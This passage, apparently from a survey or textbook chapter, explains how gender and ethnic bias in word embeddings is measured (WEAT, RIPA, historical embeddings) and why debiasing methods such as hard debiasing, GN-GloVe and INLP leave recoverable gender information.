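Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated the gender direction from pairs such as *she* and *he*. Words for race and age rarely come in matched pairs like these, so the method is hard to apply to them. Around the same time, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced a test that needs only lists of words. The test leaves the embedding unchanged and checks whether associations that psychologists had measured in people also appear in vectors trained on ordinary text.

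### From reaction times to cosines

The Word Embedding Association Test is modelled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words. In another round, the flowers and insects swap keys. Most people are faster in the first round, and psychologists treat the difference in reaction times as a measure of association.

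An embedding has no reaction times, so the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosine similarity instead. It takes two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, and defines the association of a word $w$ as

$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

Two equally large sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, are then compared by their average associations. The effect size is

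$$d = \frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x \in X} s(x, A, B) - \operatorname*{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y, A, B)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w \in X \cup Y} s(w, A, B)}$$

where the denominator is the standard deviation over all the target words together. Suppose the attributes are male and female words, the targets are two sciences and two arts, and the cosines (invented for this example) are as follows.

| Target word | Mean cosine with male words | Mean cosine with female words | Association $s$ |
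|---|---|---|---|
| *physics* | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| *chemistry* | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| *poetry* | 0.21 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| *dance* | 0.18 | 0.26 | −0.08 |

The sciences average 0.08 and the arts −0.06, a difference of 0.14. The standard deviation of the four associations is about 0.073, so $d$ is about 1.92.

A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way, and counts how often the difference between the sets' summed associations exceeds the original one. Four words can be divided in only six ways. The original division gives 0.28 and the other five give 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.28, so none exceeds it. This is still weak evidence, because chance would produce the original division one time in six. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 divisions, and a small p-value is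 much stronger evidence.

WEAT's effect size behaves differently from Cohen's $d$ in psychology, for which 0.8 conventionally counts as large. WEAT's $d$ cannot exceed 2, because its denominator includes the gap between the two sets. It would stay at 1.92 if every association in the table were divided by ten, or if 0.2 were added to each, although the addition would also put *poetry* and *dance* closer to the male words than to the female words. A high score means that the two sets separate cleanly, but it does not show how large the differences are or whether the sets lean in opposite directions.

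### Flowers, names and occupations

Caliskan and colleagues used a previously published GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from the psychological studies. In each row of the table, the first target group is associated with the first attribute.

| Targets | Attributes | $d$ in people | $d$ in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
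| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

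All eight associations reappeared, with p-values of 0.018 or less. Since the lists came from other researchers, Caliskan and colleagues could not have picked words to suit the result, though they had to drop some names that were too rare in the corpus. They warn against comparing the numbers in the two columns directly, because the "subjects" of their experiments are words rather than people. About 39,000 people took the career and family test, while the embedding's 1.81 comes from eight names of each gender. The table also includes only associations found in people, so it does not show how often WEAT detects an association that people lack.

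Two further tests used names from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical apart from the names. Candidates with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview. In the embedding, these names were also closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 on two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. This fits the view that implicit associations influenced the employers, but the evidence is indirect because the tests didn't measure the employers' own associations.

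Caliskan and colleagues measured the gender association of individual words to compare the vectors with facts about the world. They divided $s$ by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the attribute words. Across 50 occupations, this score correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of US workers who were women in 2015. Across 50 names that both men and women have, it correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census. The occupations had to be single words, so they shortened "chemical engineer" to *engineer* and left out occupations that had no suitable word.

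The high correlation complicates debiasing. The component that places *carpenter* near *man* encodes both the stereotype and the accurate information that most carpenters are men. A projection removes both because they lie along the same axis.

### A hundred years of associations

James Zou, who worked on the 2016 debiasing paper, later argued for leaving the stereotypes in. He told Stanford News (2018) that embeddings could serve as "a historical lens". In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), Garg, Schiebinger, Zou and colleagues measured how far each occupation was from the average vector for words about women and from the average for words about men. In the Google News embedding, the difference between the two distances accounted for about half of the variation in the occupations' gender balance in 2015 ($r^2 = 0.499$). A correlation of 0.90 would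 give an $r^2$ of 0.81, so how closely the two match depends a good deal on the embedding, the occupations and the measure.

They then applied the measure to nine embeddings of American English, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. The scores matched census figures less closely here, with an $r^2$ as low as 0.123, but a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in any decade. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average occupation moved closer to the words for women as more women entered those jobs. In every decade, however, occupations with equal numbers of men and women lay closer to the words for men.

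Job statistics do not fully explain the gender associations in the vectors. Garg and colleagues took the crowd ratings of occupations from the 2016 paper and calculated how much each differed from the rating predicted by the occupation's gender balance. They did the same for the embedding, and the two sets of differences correlated at 0.81. Where people exaggerate how female or male a job is, the embedding tends to err in the same direction.

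The gender associations of adjectives also changed, and they shifted more between the 1960s and the 1970s than between any other neighbouring decades. Garg and colleagues connect this shift with the women's movement. *Hysterical* was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but had left the top hundred by 1990. The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames, compared with white ones, included *barbaric*, *monstrous* and *cruel* in 1910 and *inhibited*, *passive* and *sensitive* in 1990. The method could not cover black Americans, because their surnames overlap too much with those of white Americans.

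Few surveys go back far enough to check how well these scores measure what people believed. Princeton students rated stereotypes of Chinese people in 1933, 1951 and 1969, and the ratings explain about 15 per cent of the variation in the embedding scores. Changes in the ratings between 1933 and 1969 explain 47 per cent of the variation in how the scores changed, though only for a short list of adjectives. For gender, surveys from 1977 and 1990 explain as little as a tenth of the variation. The measurements are noisy, and Garg and colleagues advise against reading much into the rank of a single word. They also note that what people wrote in 1910 may not reflect popular attitudes of the time. *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, by Jones, Amin and colleagues, supports the broad trend with embeddings of millions of digitized books from 1800 to 2000.

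### Gender across the whole vocabulary

All of these studies started with words that somebody expected to be gendered. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, instead applied the single-word test to the most frequent words in two embeddings trained on web text, GloVe and fastText. In GloVe, 77 per cent of the top 1,000 words were closer to male words than to female ones. The share fell to 65 per cent for the top 10,000 and 55 per cent for the top 100,000. The pattern in fastText was similar but slightly weaker.

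They interpret this as a masculine default in online English. The percentages count every word that leans male, however slightly, and word frequency may explain part of the pattern. Male pronouns are more frequent than female ones in most text, and an embedding also encodes frequency, so common words may lie near *he* and *his* partly because they are all common. The steady fall from 77 to 55 per cent would fit either explanation.

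Differences in content are harder to attribute to frequency. Among the 1,000 words most associated with each gender, the male clusters included engineering, sport, religion and violence, while the female clusters included appearance, kitchens, slurs and sexual content. In human ratings of about 20,000 words, those associated with men also tended to convey more dominance and arousal, and those associated with women were more positive. These features could still reveal a word's gender association after debiasing removes the gender axis.

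### What the test adds and what training adds

A non-zero WEAT score could come from the text, from the training procedure or from the test itself. Ethayarajh and colleagues examined all three. Under the conditions of their theorem on projection and retraining, an unbiased word $w$ has the same dot product with *man* and *woman*. WEAT divides those equal dot products by the lengths of the two vectors:

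$$s(w) = \frac{w \cdot \textit{man}}{\lVert w \rVert} \left( \frac{1}{\lVert \textit{man} \rVert} - \frac{1}{\lVert \textit{woman} \rVert} \right)$$

This is zero only if *man* and *woman* have equally long vectors or the dot product is zero. Since length reflects frequency, WEAT can show an association for an unbiased word merely because one attribute word is more common than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that this matters little for pairs such as *man* and *woman*, which are about equally frequent, and more for lists such as pleasant and unpleasant words. They say the flaw makes WEAT overestimate bias, but under the formula, unequal lengths could also hide part of a real association.

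Their other objection concerns tests with one word in each set. The effect size is then always 2 or −2, however small the cosines are. *Door* comes out as more male than *curtain* when the attributes are *masculine* and *feminine*, but as more female when they are *man* and *woman*, and both results have a p-value of 0. Two target words allow only two divisions, so a p-value of 0 here means that the other division did not score higher, which is true half the time by chance. Lists of eight or more words give the permutation test many more divisions to compare, but the effect size can still be near its maximum when the cosines barely differ.

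As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA). For gender, it is a word's component $w \cdot g$ along the gender direction, measured without first rescaling the word to length 1. If a single pair $(x, y)$ defines $g$ and the skip-gram vectors reproduce their table exactly, then

$$w \cdot g \;\propto\; \log \frac{p(w \mid x)}{p(w \mid y)}$$

The right-hand side can be calculated from word counts, without an embedding. RIPA therefore lets researchers compare how gendered a word is in the text with how gendered it becomes in training. It has no significance test, because the vectors alone do not show how many co-occurrences an association is based on.

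For a skip-gram embedding of Wikipedia, the average sizes of the association were as follows.

| Words | In the corpus | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 200 neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 |

*Nurse* went from −0.190 in the corpus to −1.047 in the embedding, where negative means female. *Doctor* leaned slightly female in the corpus and less so in the embedding, so the embedding does not amplify every association. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to indirect similarity. Training draws two words together if they often appear near the same words, even when they seldom appear together, and *nurse* appears near many of the same words as *woman*.

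The corpus column depends on two constants that the researchers estimated. The close match for neutral words suggests that the estimates are about right. The choice of stereotyped words is a more serious concern, because they came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated with another embedding. Words selected for being strongly gendered in one embedding will probably be strongly gendered in the next, which may explain some of the apparent amplification.

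Ethayarajh and colleagues also used RIPA to decide which words should keep their gender. They built a second axis from stereotyped differences such as *doctor* minus *midwife*, and debiased a word only if it had a larger component along this axis than along the ordinary gender axis. This preserved 95 per cent of the strongly gendered analogies that were appropriate and 37 per cent of those that were biased. Using the 2016 list of gendered words instead preserved 17 per cent of the appropriate analogies and 80 per cent of the biased ones. Both versions used the same projection, so the difference came entirely from which words were debiased.

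### Tracing a score to newspaper articles

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) looked for the individual documents responsible for a WEAT score. They estimated how deleting each document would change the score, because retraining the embedding more than a million times, once per document, would be impossible. GloVe's co-occurrence table is the sum of the tables for each document, so a document can be removed by subtracting its counts. They then made the simplifying assumption that the context vectors and constants stay fixed. Each word vector then solves its own least-squares problem, which let them estimate how the few vectors used in the test would move.

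They checked the estimates by removing sets of articles and retraining. Predicted and actual changes agreed closely, with an $r^2$ of at least 0.985 in every configuration. Their main example was the association of science with male words and the arts with female words in twenty years of the *New York Times*, which had an effect size of 1.14. Removing 0.07 per cent of the articles reversed the association. Removing the 10,000 most influential articles, under 1 per cent of the corpus, also cut the effect in a word2vec embedding from 1.35 to 0.11 without noticeably changing accuracy on analogies.

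Most of the influential articles make sense. Obituaries of male scientists strengthened the association, as did "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", a list of almost entirely men. An article on the glass ceiling in astronomy weakened it. Some influential articles contained only words related to the test's science or arts words, not the words themselves, so a search for sentences that mention both *she* and *physics* would miss these articles.

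The reversal partly reflects a weakness of the test, and it doesn't show that a thousand articles had made the newspaper's language sexist. Many of the influential articles contained *astronomy* or *hers*, each the rarest word in its list. Rare words have few co-occurrences, so a handful of articles can move their vectors a long way, and WEAT gives them the same weight as common words. Someone could bring a WEAT score to zero by deleting well-chosen articles while leaving nearly all of the text about men, women and science unchanged.

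### From a score to a system's behaviour

WEAT is most reliable as a description of a corpus, provided the result holds up with other word lists. Claims about society need outside evidence, such as the census figures and surveys that Garg and colleagues used. Predicting what a program will do requires knowing how the program uses the vectors. In a 2016 preprint of their paper, Caliskan and colleagues imagine a crude program that rates film reviews by scoring each word's vector for pleasantness and adding up the scores. A review that names European American actors would score higher than the same review with African American names. This prediction is safe because the program performs nearly the same calculation as the test.

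Most programs train further layers on top of the embedding, and those layers may or may not use the association. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained word2vec and fastText embeddings and made each one more or less biased, by dropping stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text or by moving chosen word vectors closer together or further apart. They then trained applications on the altered embeddings and compared WEAT scores with how much the applications' accuracy differed between groups.

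One application was coreference resolution, or deciding whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system might link *she* to the nurse instead of the farmer. The other was hate speech detection, in English and Spanish. WEAT scores and the accuracy gaps correlated moderately well in a few conditions, but most conditions had no correlation or a negative one. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to indicate that a bias exists, and later researchers began using it as a predictor without establishing that it could predict anything.

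Part of the mismatch came from the word lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT words taken from the application's own test data. The correlations for coreference became moderate to high, while those for hate speech stayed close to zero. Even for coreference, an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 produced an accuracy gap of about 0.1 between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a measure of a language model's internal gender bias had correlated strongly with the model's behaviour on a task, but the correlation vanished ($r^2 = 0.025$) when the researchers computed the measure on a different dataset. A bias score may therefore predict behaviour on the data used to compute it but not on other data.

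Researchers soon applied the WEAT word lists to language models. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) placed the words in short sentence templates and used the model's word probabilities instead of cosines. Researchers can also ask current models about an association and then give them a decision it might affect. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) compared eight models' associations with their decisions, using Chilean surnames that suggest wealth. In the association test, each model had to divide 100 points among universities or schools of different status based on a surname alone. In the decision test, it scored applicants with identical records but different surnames for jobs, fellowships, university places or legal aid.

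Seven of the eight models gave clearly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones. The difference ranged from 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models did not favor rare surnames with no particular status in the same way, so unfamiliarity does not explain the result. In the decisions, five models, including Gemini, treated elite and common surnames equally to within a tenth of a standard deviation, and none of the other three clearly favored elite surnames. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20 ($p = 0.63$).

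That correlation is weak evidence by itself, since there are only eight models and their decisions hardly varied. Gemini's results are more informative, because the model showed a very strong association but almost no effect on decisions. The main decision test gave models explicit weights for each kind of evidence, so a surname could have little influence. But in a version without the weights, elite surnames had no advantage that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

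## The experiments that recovered gender after its removal

Hard debiasing sets the gender component of every neutral word to zero, and much of the 2016 evaluation only confirmed that it had. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tried to sort the words that had leaned most strongly male or female before debiasing back into those two groups, using only the debiased vectors. Depending on the method, they sorted between 86 and 97 per cent of the words correctly, compared with the half expected from guessing. They tested two embeddings, which different groups had debiased in different ways.

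### An embedding with a coordinate for gender

The experiments used two debiased embeddings. One was the Google News embedding after hard debiasing, and the other was GN-GloVe (gender-neutral GloVe), which Zhao, Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018). They objected to the 2016 method because it relies on a classifier to find the neutral words, so the classifier's mistakes carry over into the debiasing, and because it deletes gender information that applications in medicine or social science may need. GN-GloVe keeps that information but is designed to confine it to the last coordinate of each vector. Anyone who wants neutral vectors can drop that coordinate.

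Write $w^{(g)}$ for the last coordinate and $w^{(a)}$ for the rest. Training minimises

$$J = J_G + \lambda_d J_D + \lambda_e J_E$$

where $J_G$ is the ordinary GloVe loss and the other two terms, in the version that Zhao and colleagues mainly used, are

$$J_D = -\Big\lvert \sum_{w \in M} w^{(g)} - \sum_{w \in F} w^{(g)} \Big\rvert, \qquad J_E = \sum_{w \in N} \left( v_g \cdot w^{(a)} \right)^2$$

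$M$ and $F$ are the sets of words that are male and female by definition, and $J_D$ pushes their last coordinates apart. $N$ is the set of neutral words, and $J_E$ penalises any component of their other coordinates along a gender direction $v_g$. The program re-estimates $v_g$ at the start of each pass through the data by averaging the differences between paired male and female words. So GN-GloVe uses much the same definition of bias as hard debiasing, but applies it as a penalty during training instead of a correction afterwards.

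By that definition, GN-GloVe removed less bias than hard debiasing. The average component of occupations along *he* minus *she* was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 in GloVe after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe was better at distinguishing definitions from stereotypes. In a test with four word pairs to choose from, it picked a pair like *waiter* and *waitress* as the best match for *he* and *she* 97.7 per cent of the time, against 80.2 per cent for GloVe, although its training had used 20 of the 22 correct pairs as seed words. Zhao and colleagues concluded that GN-GloVe isolates gender information.

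### Clusters, neighbours and a classifier

Gonen and Goldberg removed the words that each method treats as gendered by definition, which left 26,189 words in the Google News embedding and 47,698 in GN-GloVe. They scored each remaining Google News word by its component along *he* minus *she* in the embedding before debiasing. For GN-GloVe, they computed the same score in ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text. Then they looked for traces of these scores in the debiased vectors.

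For the clustering test, they took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words and split them into two groups using k-means, an algorithm that groups points around central points without seeing any labels. They then checked how well the groups matched which way each word had originally leaned.

Gonen and Goldberg next used a new measure, bias by neighbours. After debiasing, *nurse* is no closer to *she* than to *he*, but its neighbours may still include *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. For each word, Gonen and Goldberg calculated the share of its nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male, and correlated this with the word's own bias score before debiasing. They repeated the test for professions alone.

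Finally, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. The classifier was a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved boundaries between groups.

| Test | Google News | After hard debiasing | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Bias by neighbours, correlation with original bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
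| The same for professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Debiasing had some effect. The classifier's errors on the Google News words rose from about 70 in 4,000 to about 445, and original bias accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in the professions' neighbourhoods, down from 56 per cent. But with a gender-neutral embedding, the figures in the first and last rows would have been close to 50 per cent.

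K-means finds the largest split in a set of points, while a trained classifier can also pick up a minor difference. The clustering score of 92.5 per cent therefore means that gender, or something that closely follows it, is still the main difference among those 1,000 words. GN-GloVe scored lower than the hard-debiased embedding on clustering and higher on classification, which suggests that gender was less prominent in its vectors but even easier to predict from them with some labelled examples.

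Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three of the association tests by Caliskan and colleagues: career and family, mathematics and arts, and science and arts. They used first names to represent gender in all three, because both debiasing methods deal directly with words such as *girl* and *brother*. Every association was still statistically significant, and the largest p-value was 0.047, for science and male names in the hard-debiased embedding. The p-values show that the sets still separate, but they don't measure how much debiasing weakened the associations.

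Dawkins (2021) got similar results in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* after applying hard debiasing to GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. The clusters matched gender for 79.0 per cent of words, and an RBF classifier reached 94.6 per cent. For GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate, the figures were 85.3 and 99.4 per cent, so the supposedly neutral coordinates still contained gender information. A linear classifier also reached 92.5 per cent on the hard-debiased vectors, so most of the surviving gender information lay along other linear directions.

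*Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) reports the clustering test for three Dutch embeddings. In two of them, the clusters matched gender almost perfectly before and after hard debiasing. In the third, the words had hardly clustered by gender to begin with, and accuracy went from 0.611 to 0.605.

### Why the neighbours stay where they are

Gonen and Goldberg's explanation is that most pairs of words remain about as similar as they were. The arithmetic bears this out. Let two words of length 1 have components $a$ and $b$ along the gender direction. After neutralizing and rescaling, their cosine is

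$$\cos(w', v') = \frac{w \cdot v - ab}{\sqrt{(1 - a^2)(1 - b^2)}}$$

If two words both have a component of 0.08 along the gender direction, the average for occupations in the Google News embedding, and start with a cosine of 0.5, the projection lowers their cosine to 0.497. Even if both have a component of 0.3, the cosine only falls to 0.45. The projection changes how a neutral word relates to *he* and *she*, because those words differ mainly along the gender direction, but it barely changes how *nurse* relates to *receptionist*, because those two are similar in many other dimensions.

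Some of that remaining similarity still comes from gender. George, Chew and Needell (2023) illustrate this in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* with an invented corpus in which *engineer* refers to a man twice as often as to a woman, and writers call male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones. If *engineer* referred to men and women equally often, it would occur with *handsome* only six-sevenths as often. The other seventh is due to gender, but it is counted as co-occurrence between *engineer* and *handsome*, neither of which is a gendered word. The effect is present even in sentences without a pronoun, since the engineer in them is still more likely to be a man. Making each word equally close to *he* and *she* does not correct their closeness to each other.

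Dawkins measured this in the Wikipedia vectors, using 32 adjectives that people stereotypically apply to women, such as *lovely* and *hysterical*. Their average cosine similarity was 0.069 higher with explicitly female words than with explicitly male ones, and hard debiasing reduced this gap to zero. It was also 0.064 higher with female-stereotyped occupations than with male-stereotyped ones, but debiasing reduced that gap only to 0.047.

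Gonen and Goldberg say that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. A word's position comes from all of its co-occurrences. If a word often appears near others that are typical of writing about women, its vector will usually have a female component, so that component is a good indicator of the association. Setting the component to zero leaves the rest of the vector, and the associations it records, in place. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a related explanation, that a projection guarantees neutrality only for the word pairs that define it.

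### Gender or subject matter

Gonen and Goldberg call the debiasing "mostly superficial", but they also credit the 2016 method with perfectly removing the gender direction from neutral words, as it was designed to do. In the 2016 paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues also named indirect bias, proposed the measure $\beta$ for it, and listed reducing gender associations among neutral words as one of their goals. Gonen and Goldberg object that the paper treated indirect bias mostly as a nuance and didn't measure how widespread it was before and after debiasing.

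Another of the 2016 goals was to preserve meaningful associations within stereotyped categories, such as words about fashion or football. This goal conflicts with the clustering test. A useful embedding should keep fashion words close to each other and football words close to each other. An algorithm can then separate the two groups, and the result will largely match the words' original gender scores. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave *mathematician* and *geometry* as an example of two male-leaning words that are similar for reasons other than gender.

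The words in Gonen and Goldberg's test make this a serious concern. Their examples of strongly male words include *rookie*, *journeyman*, *training camp*, *teammates* and *knee surgery*, all common on sports pages. The female examples include *bra*, *breastfeeding*, *sew* and *diets*. They drew the classifier's training and test words from the same pool, so it could have scored well by separating sport from clothing and childcare. The professions are a partial control because they are all jobs. Among them, the correlation fell furthest in the hard-debiased embedding. But jobs also differ in topic, and care work is both a topic and a female stereotype.

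Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, argue that the groups may have survived because the debiasing was incomplete, or because they reflect something independent of gender, such as types of occupation that happen to line up with stereotypes. Since the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, they do not accept the results as evidence against cosine-based measures. George and colleagues add that a word's stereotype can be partly guessed from its ordinary meaning, so nobody knows how far apart stereotyped words ought to be, and 50 per cent accuracy may be the wrong target.

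*Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues, 2020) tries to separate the two by counting only those neighbours whose similarity to a word depends heavily on gender, meaning that their $\beta$ is above a threshold. In the GloVe embedding it examines, the second-nearest neighbour of *schoolteacher* is *homemaker* and the fourth is *housewife*. The paper's debiasing method, RAN-Debias, pushes a word away from such neighbours while keeping it close to its original position. In Dawkins's tests, RAN-Debias cut the paper's measure for the whole neutral vocabulary from 0.115 to 0.040, but an RBF classifier still recovered the original gender of 96.0 per cent of words.

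That could mean that the classifier mostly uses subject matter. It could also mean that $\beta$ misses much of the gender information, because it measures only the similarity that disappears when the gender direction is removed. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, since the method Gonen and Goldberg criticised has the same limitation.

The distinction may not matter to a company that screens job applications. Gonen and Goldberg dismiss stereotyped analogies as "party tricks" and worry more about a classifier trained on biased hiring records, which could learn to prefer men from words that are merely associated with men. *Softball* on a résumé can reveal an applicant's gender even if its vector contains only facts about sport. The distinction matters a great deal to someone studying the model, because a classifier that predicts gender from the vectors shows that they contain something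 correlated with gender, which need not be a representation of gender.

### From the vectors to a system's decisions

Dawkins tested debiased embeddings in coreference resolution, whereas Gonen and Goldberg had not tested them in any application. The usual test for bias in this task, WinoBias, uses sentences with *he* or *she*. Hard debiasing of the GloVe vectors reduced the performance gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences from 29.0 points to 7.4.

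Dawkins then wrote sentences with no gendered words, such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", and versions with the two occupations swapped. The system did better when the adjective fitted the stereotype of the occupation, by 17.4 points with the original vectors and 14.3 with the hard-debiased ones. This pattern is expected from the geometry, because the projection breaks the link between *nurse* and *she* but mostly leaves the one between *nurse* and *beautiful*. Some of the remaining gap may come from the contextual ELMo vectors that the system also used, which Dawkins had not debiased.

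However, information that a classifier can recover does not always affect the output. When Dawkins added copies of the training sentences with the gendered words swapped, the gap for GN-GloVe fell from 18.3 points to 2.4, although a classifier could recover gender from the same vectors with 99.4 per cent accuracy. The same change raised the gap for the hard-debiased vectors to 27.0 points, which is hard to explain and a reason for caution. The test has 4,096 sentences of each kind, but they combine only 64 occupations and adjectives, so a few words can have a large effect on the score.

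### Testing the geometric assumption

Gender might also have survived because it does not lie along a straight line. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested this by building a curved version of the 2016 method. They used kernels, functions that give the dot product of two vectors after mapping them into a much larger space. A flat subspace of the larger space can correspond to a curved surface in the original one. They then found and removed the top gender components in the larger space, as the 2016 method does in the original one. Since the result has no exact counterpart among ordinary word vectors, they corrected the similarities between words instead:

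$$\text{corrected similarity}(w, v) = \kappa(w, v) - \sum_{k} c_k(w)\, c_k(v)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the kernel and $c_k(w)$ is the word's component along the $k$th removed direction. When the kernel is the ordinary dot product, this reduces to the 2016 projection. For the Google News embedding, the linear method and the version with an RBF kernel gave nearly the same results.

| Measure | Original | Linear removal | RBF removal |
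|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, career and family | 1.62 | 1.33 | 1.32 |
| WEAT, mathematics and arts | 1.00 | −0.54 | −0.76 |
| WEAT, science and arts | 1.16 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Bias by neighbours, professions | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.678 |
| Classifier accuracy | 97.4% | 70.2% | 71.6% |

A sigmoid kernel did about as well, and a Laplace kernel did worse on most measures. Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace is suitable for representing gender bias, but noted that another non-linear method might do better.

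The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that these kernels do not improve on linear removal when both methods start from the same few word pairs. Both methods left the classifier about 20 points above chance. The accuracy of 70.2 per cent is also well below the 88.9 per cent that Gonen and Goldberg found with the same embedding and a similar classifier. Vargas and Cotterell neutralized every word and skipped the equalizing step, but neither change should matter much for words neutralized in both studies. The comparison between linear and curved removal is therefore more reliable than the accuracy itself.

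Both authors later worked on *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022), which complicates their conclusion. The study removed a direction optimised to stop linear classifiers from predicting gender. A classifier with a kernel could still predict gender with over 99 per cent accuracy, from GloVe vectors and from those of the language model BERT. When the removal also used a kernel, classifiers with that kernel failed, but others with different kernels recovered the information. So some gender information does survive in a non-linear form. The 2016 projection also leaves information that a linear classifier can recover, since Dawkins's reached 92.5 per cent.

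If removing one direction is not enough, one could remove more of the components derived from the gendered pairs. Kresin and colleagues tried this, but direct bias had already collapsed once they removed the top component, which accounted for about 48 per cent of the variance. When they removed each component on its own, again only the top one had much effect on direct bias.

WEAT scores behaved much less regularly. They fell more slowly as Kresin and colleagues removed more components, sometimes rose again, and followed a different course in each embedding. No single component made a large difference. Kresin and colleagues infer that these associations are spread over many dimensions. The later components may instead have little to do with gender and reflect other differences between *he* and *she* or *mother* and *father*, such as a second meaning. The Vargas and Cotterell results are similarly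 irregular. The same linear removal hardly affected the association between gender and careers but reversed the one between gender and mathematics.

The extra removals also left words with fewer of their original nearest neighbours, so they disrupted some of the embeddings' structure without reliably weakening the associations.

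## Learning which directions to remove

Gonen and Goldberg's classifier could still sort words by gender after hard debiasing, so it must have relied on directions that hard debiasing had not removed. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which Gonen and Goldberg co-wrote, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the directions the classifier used, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

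### One classifier at a time

INLP starts with a set of vectors and a label for each, such as male or female. A linear classifier learns a direction $w$ and predicts the label of a vector $x$ from the dot product $w \cdot x$. The vectors for which this product is zero form the classifier's nullspace, and the classifier predicts the same label for all of them. INLP projects each vector onto the nullspace using the 2016 formula, with $w$, rescaled to length 1, in place of $g$.

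Removing one classifier's direction is rarely enough. Suppose one coordinate separates male from female words perfectly, and another agrees with it for 80 per cent of the words. The first classifier can put nearly all its weight on the perfect coordinate. Once that coordinate is removed, a second classifier can still reach 80 per cent accuracy using the other one. After enough rounds of training and removal, the vectors are linearly guarded, meaning no linear classifier can beat always guessing the most common label.

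Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Training starts with every weight at zero, and each step adds a multiple of some training vector to the weights. In the second round, every training vector is already at right angles to $w_1$, so any sum of them is too, and $w_2 \cdot w_1 = 0$. Schmidt's second rejection probably restored a little of what the first had removed, but here that cannot happen. After $n$ rounds with two classes, the combined projection is

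$$P = I - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i w_i^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Other ways of training a classifier may not give exactly perpendicular directions, so the published code computes the projection onto the shared nullspace directly.

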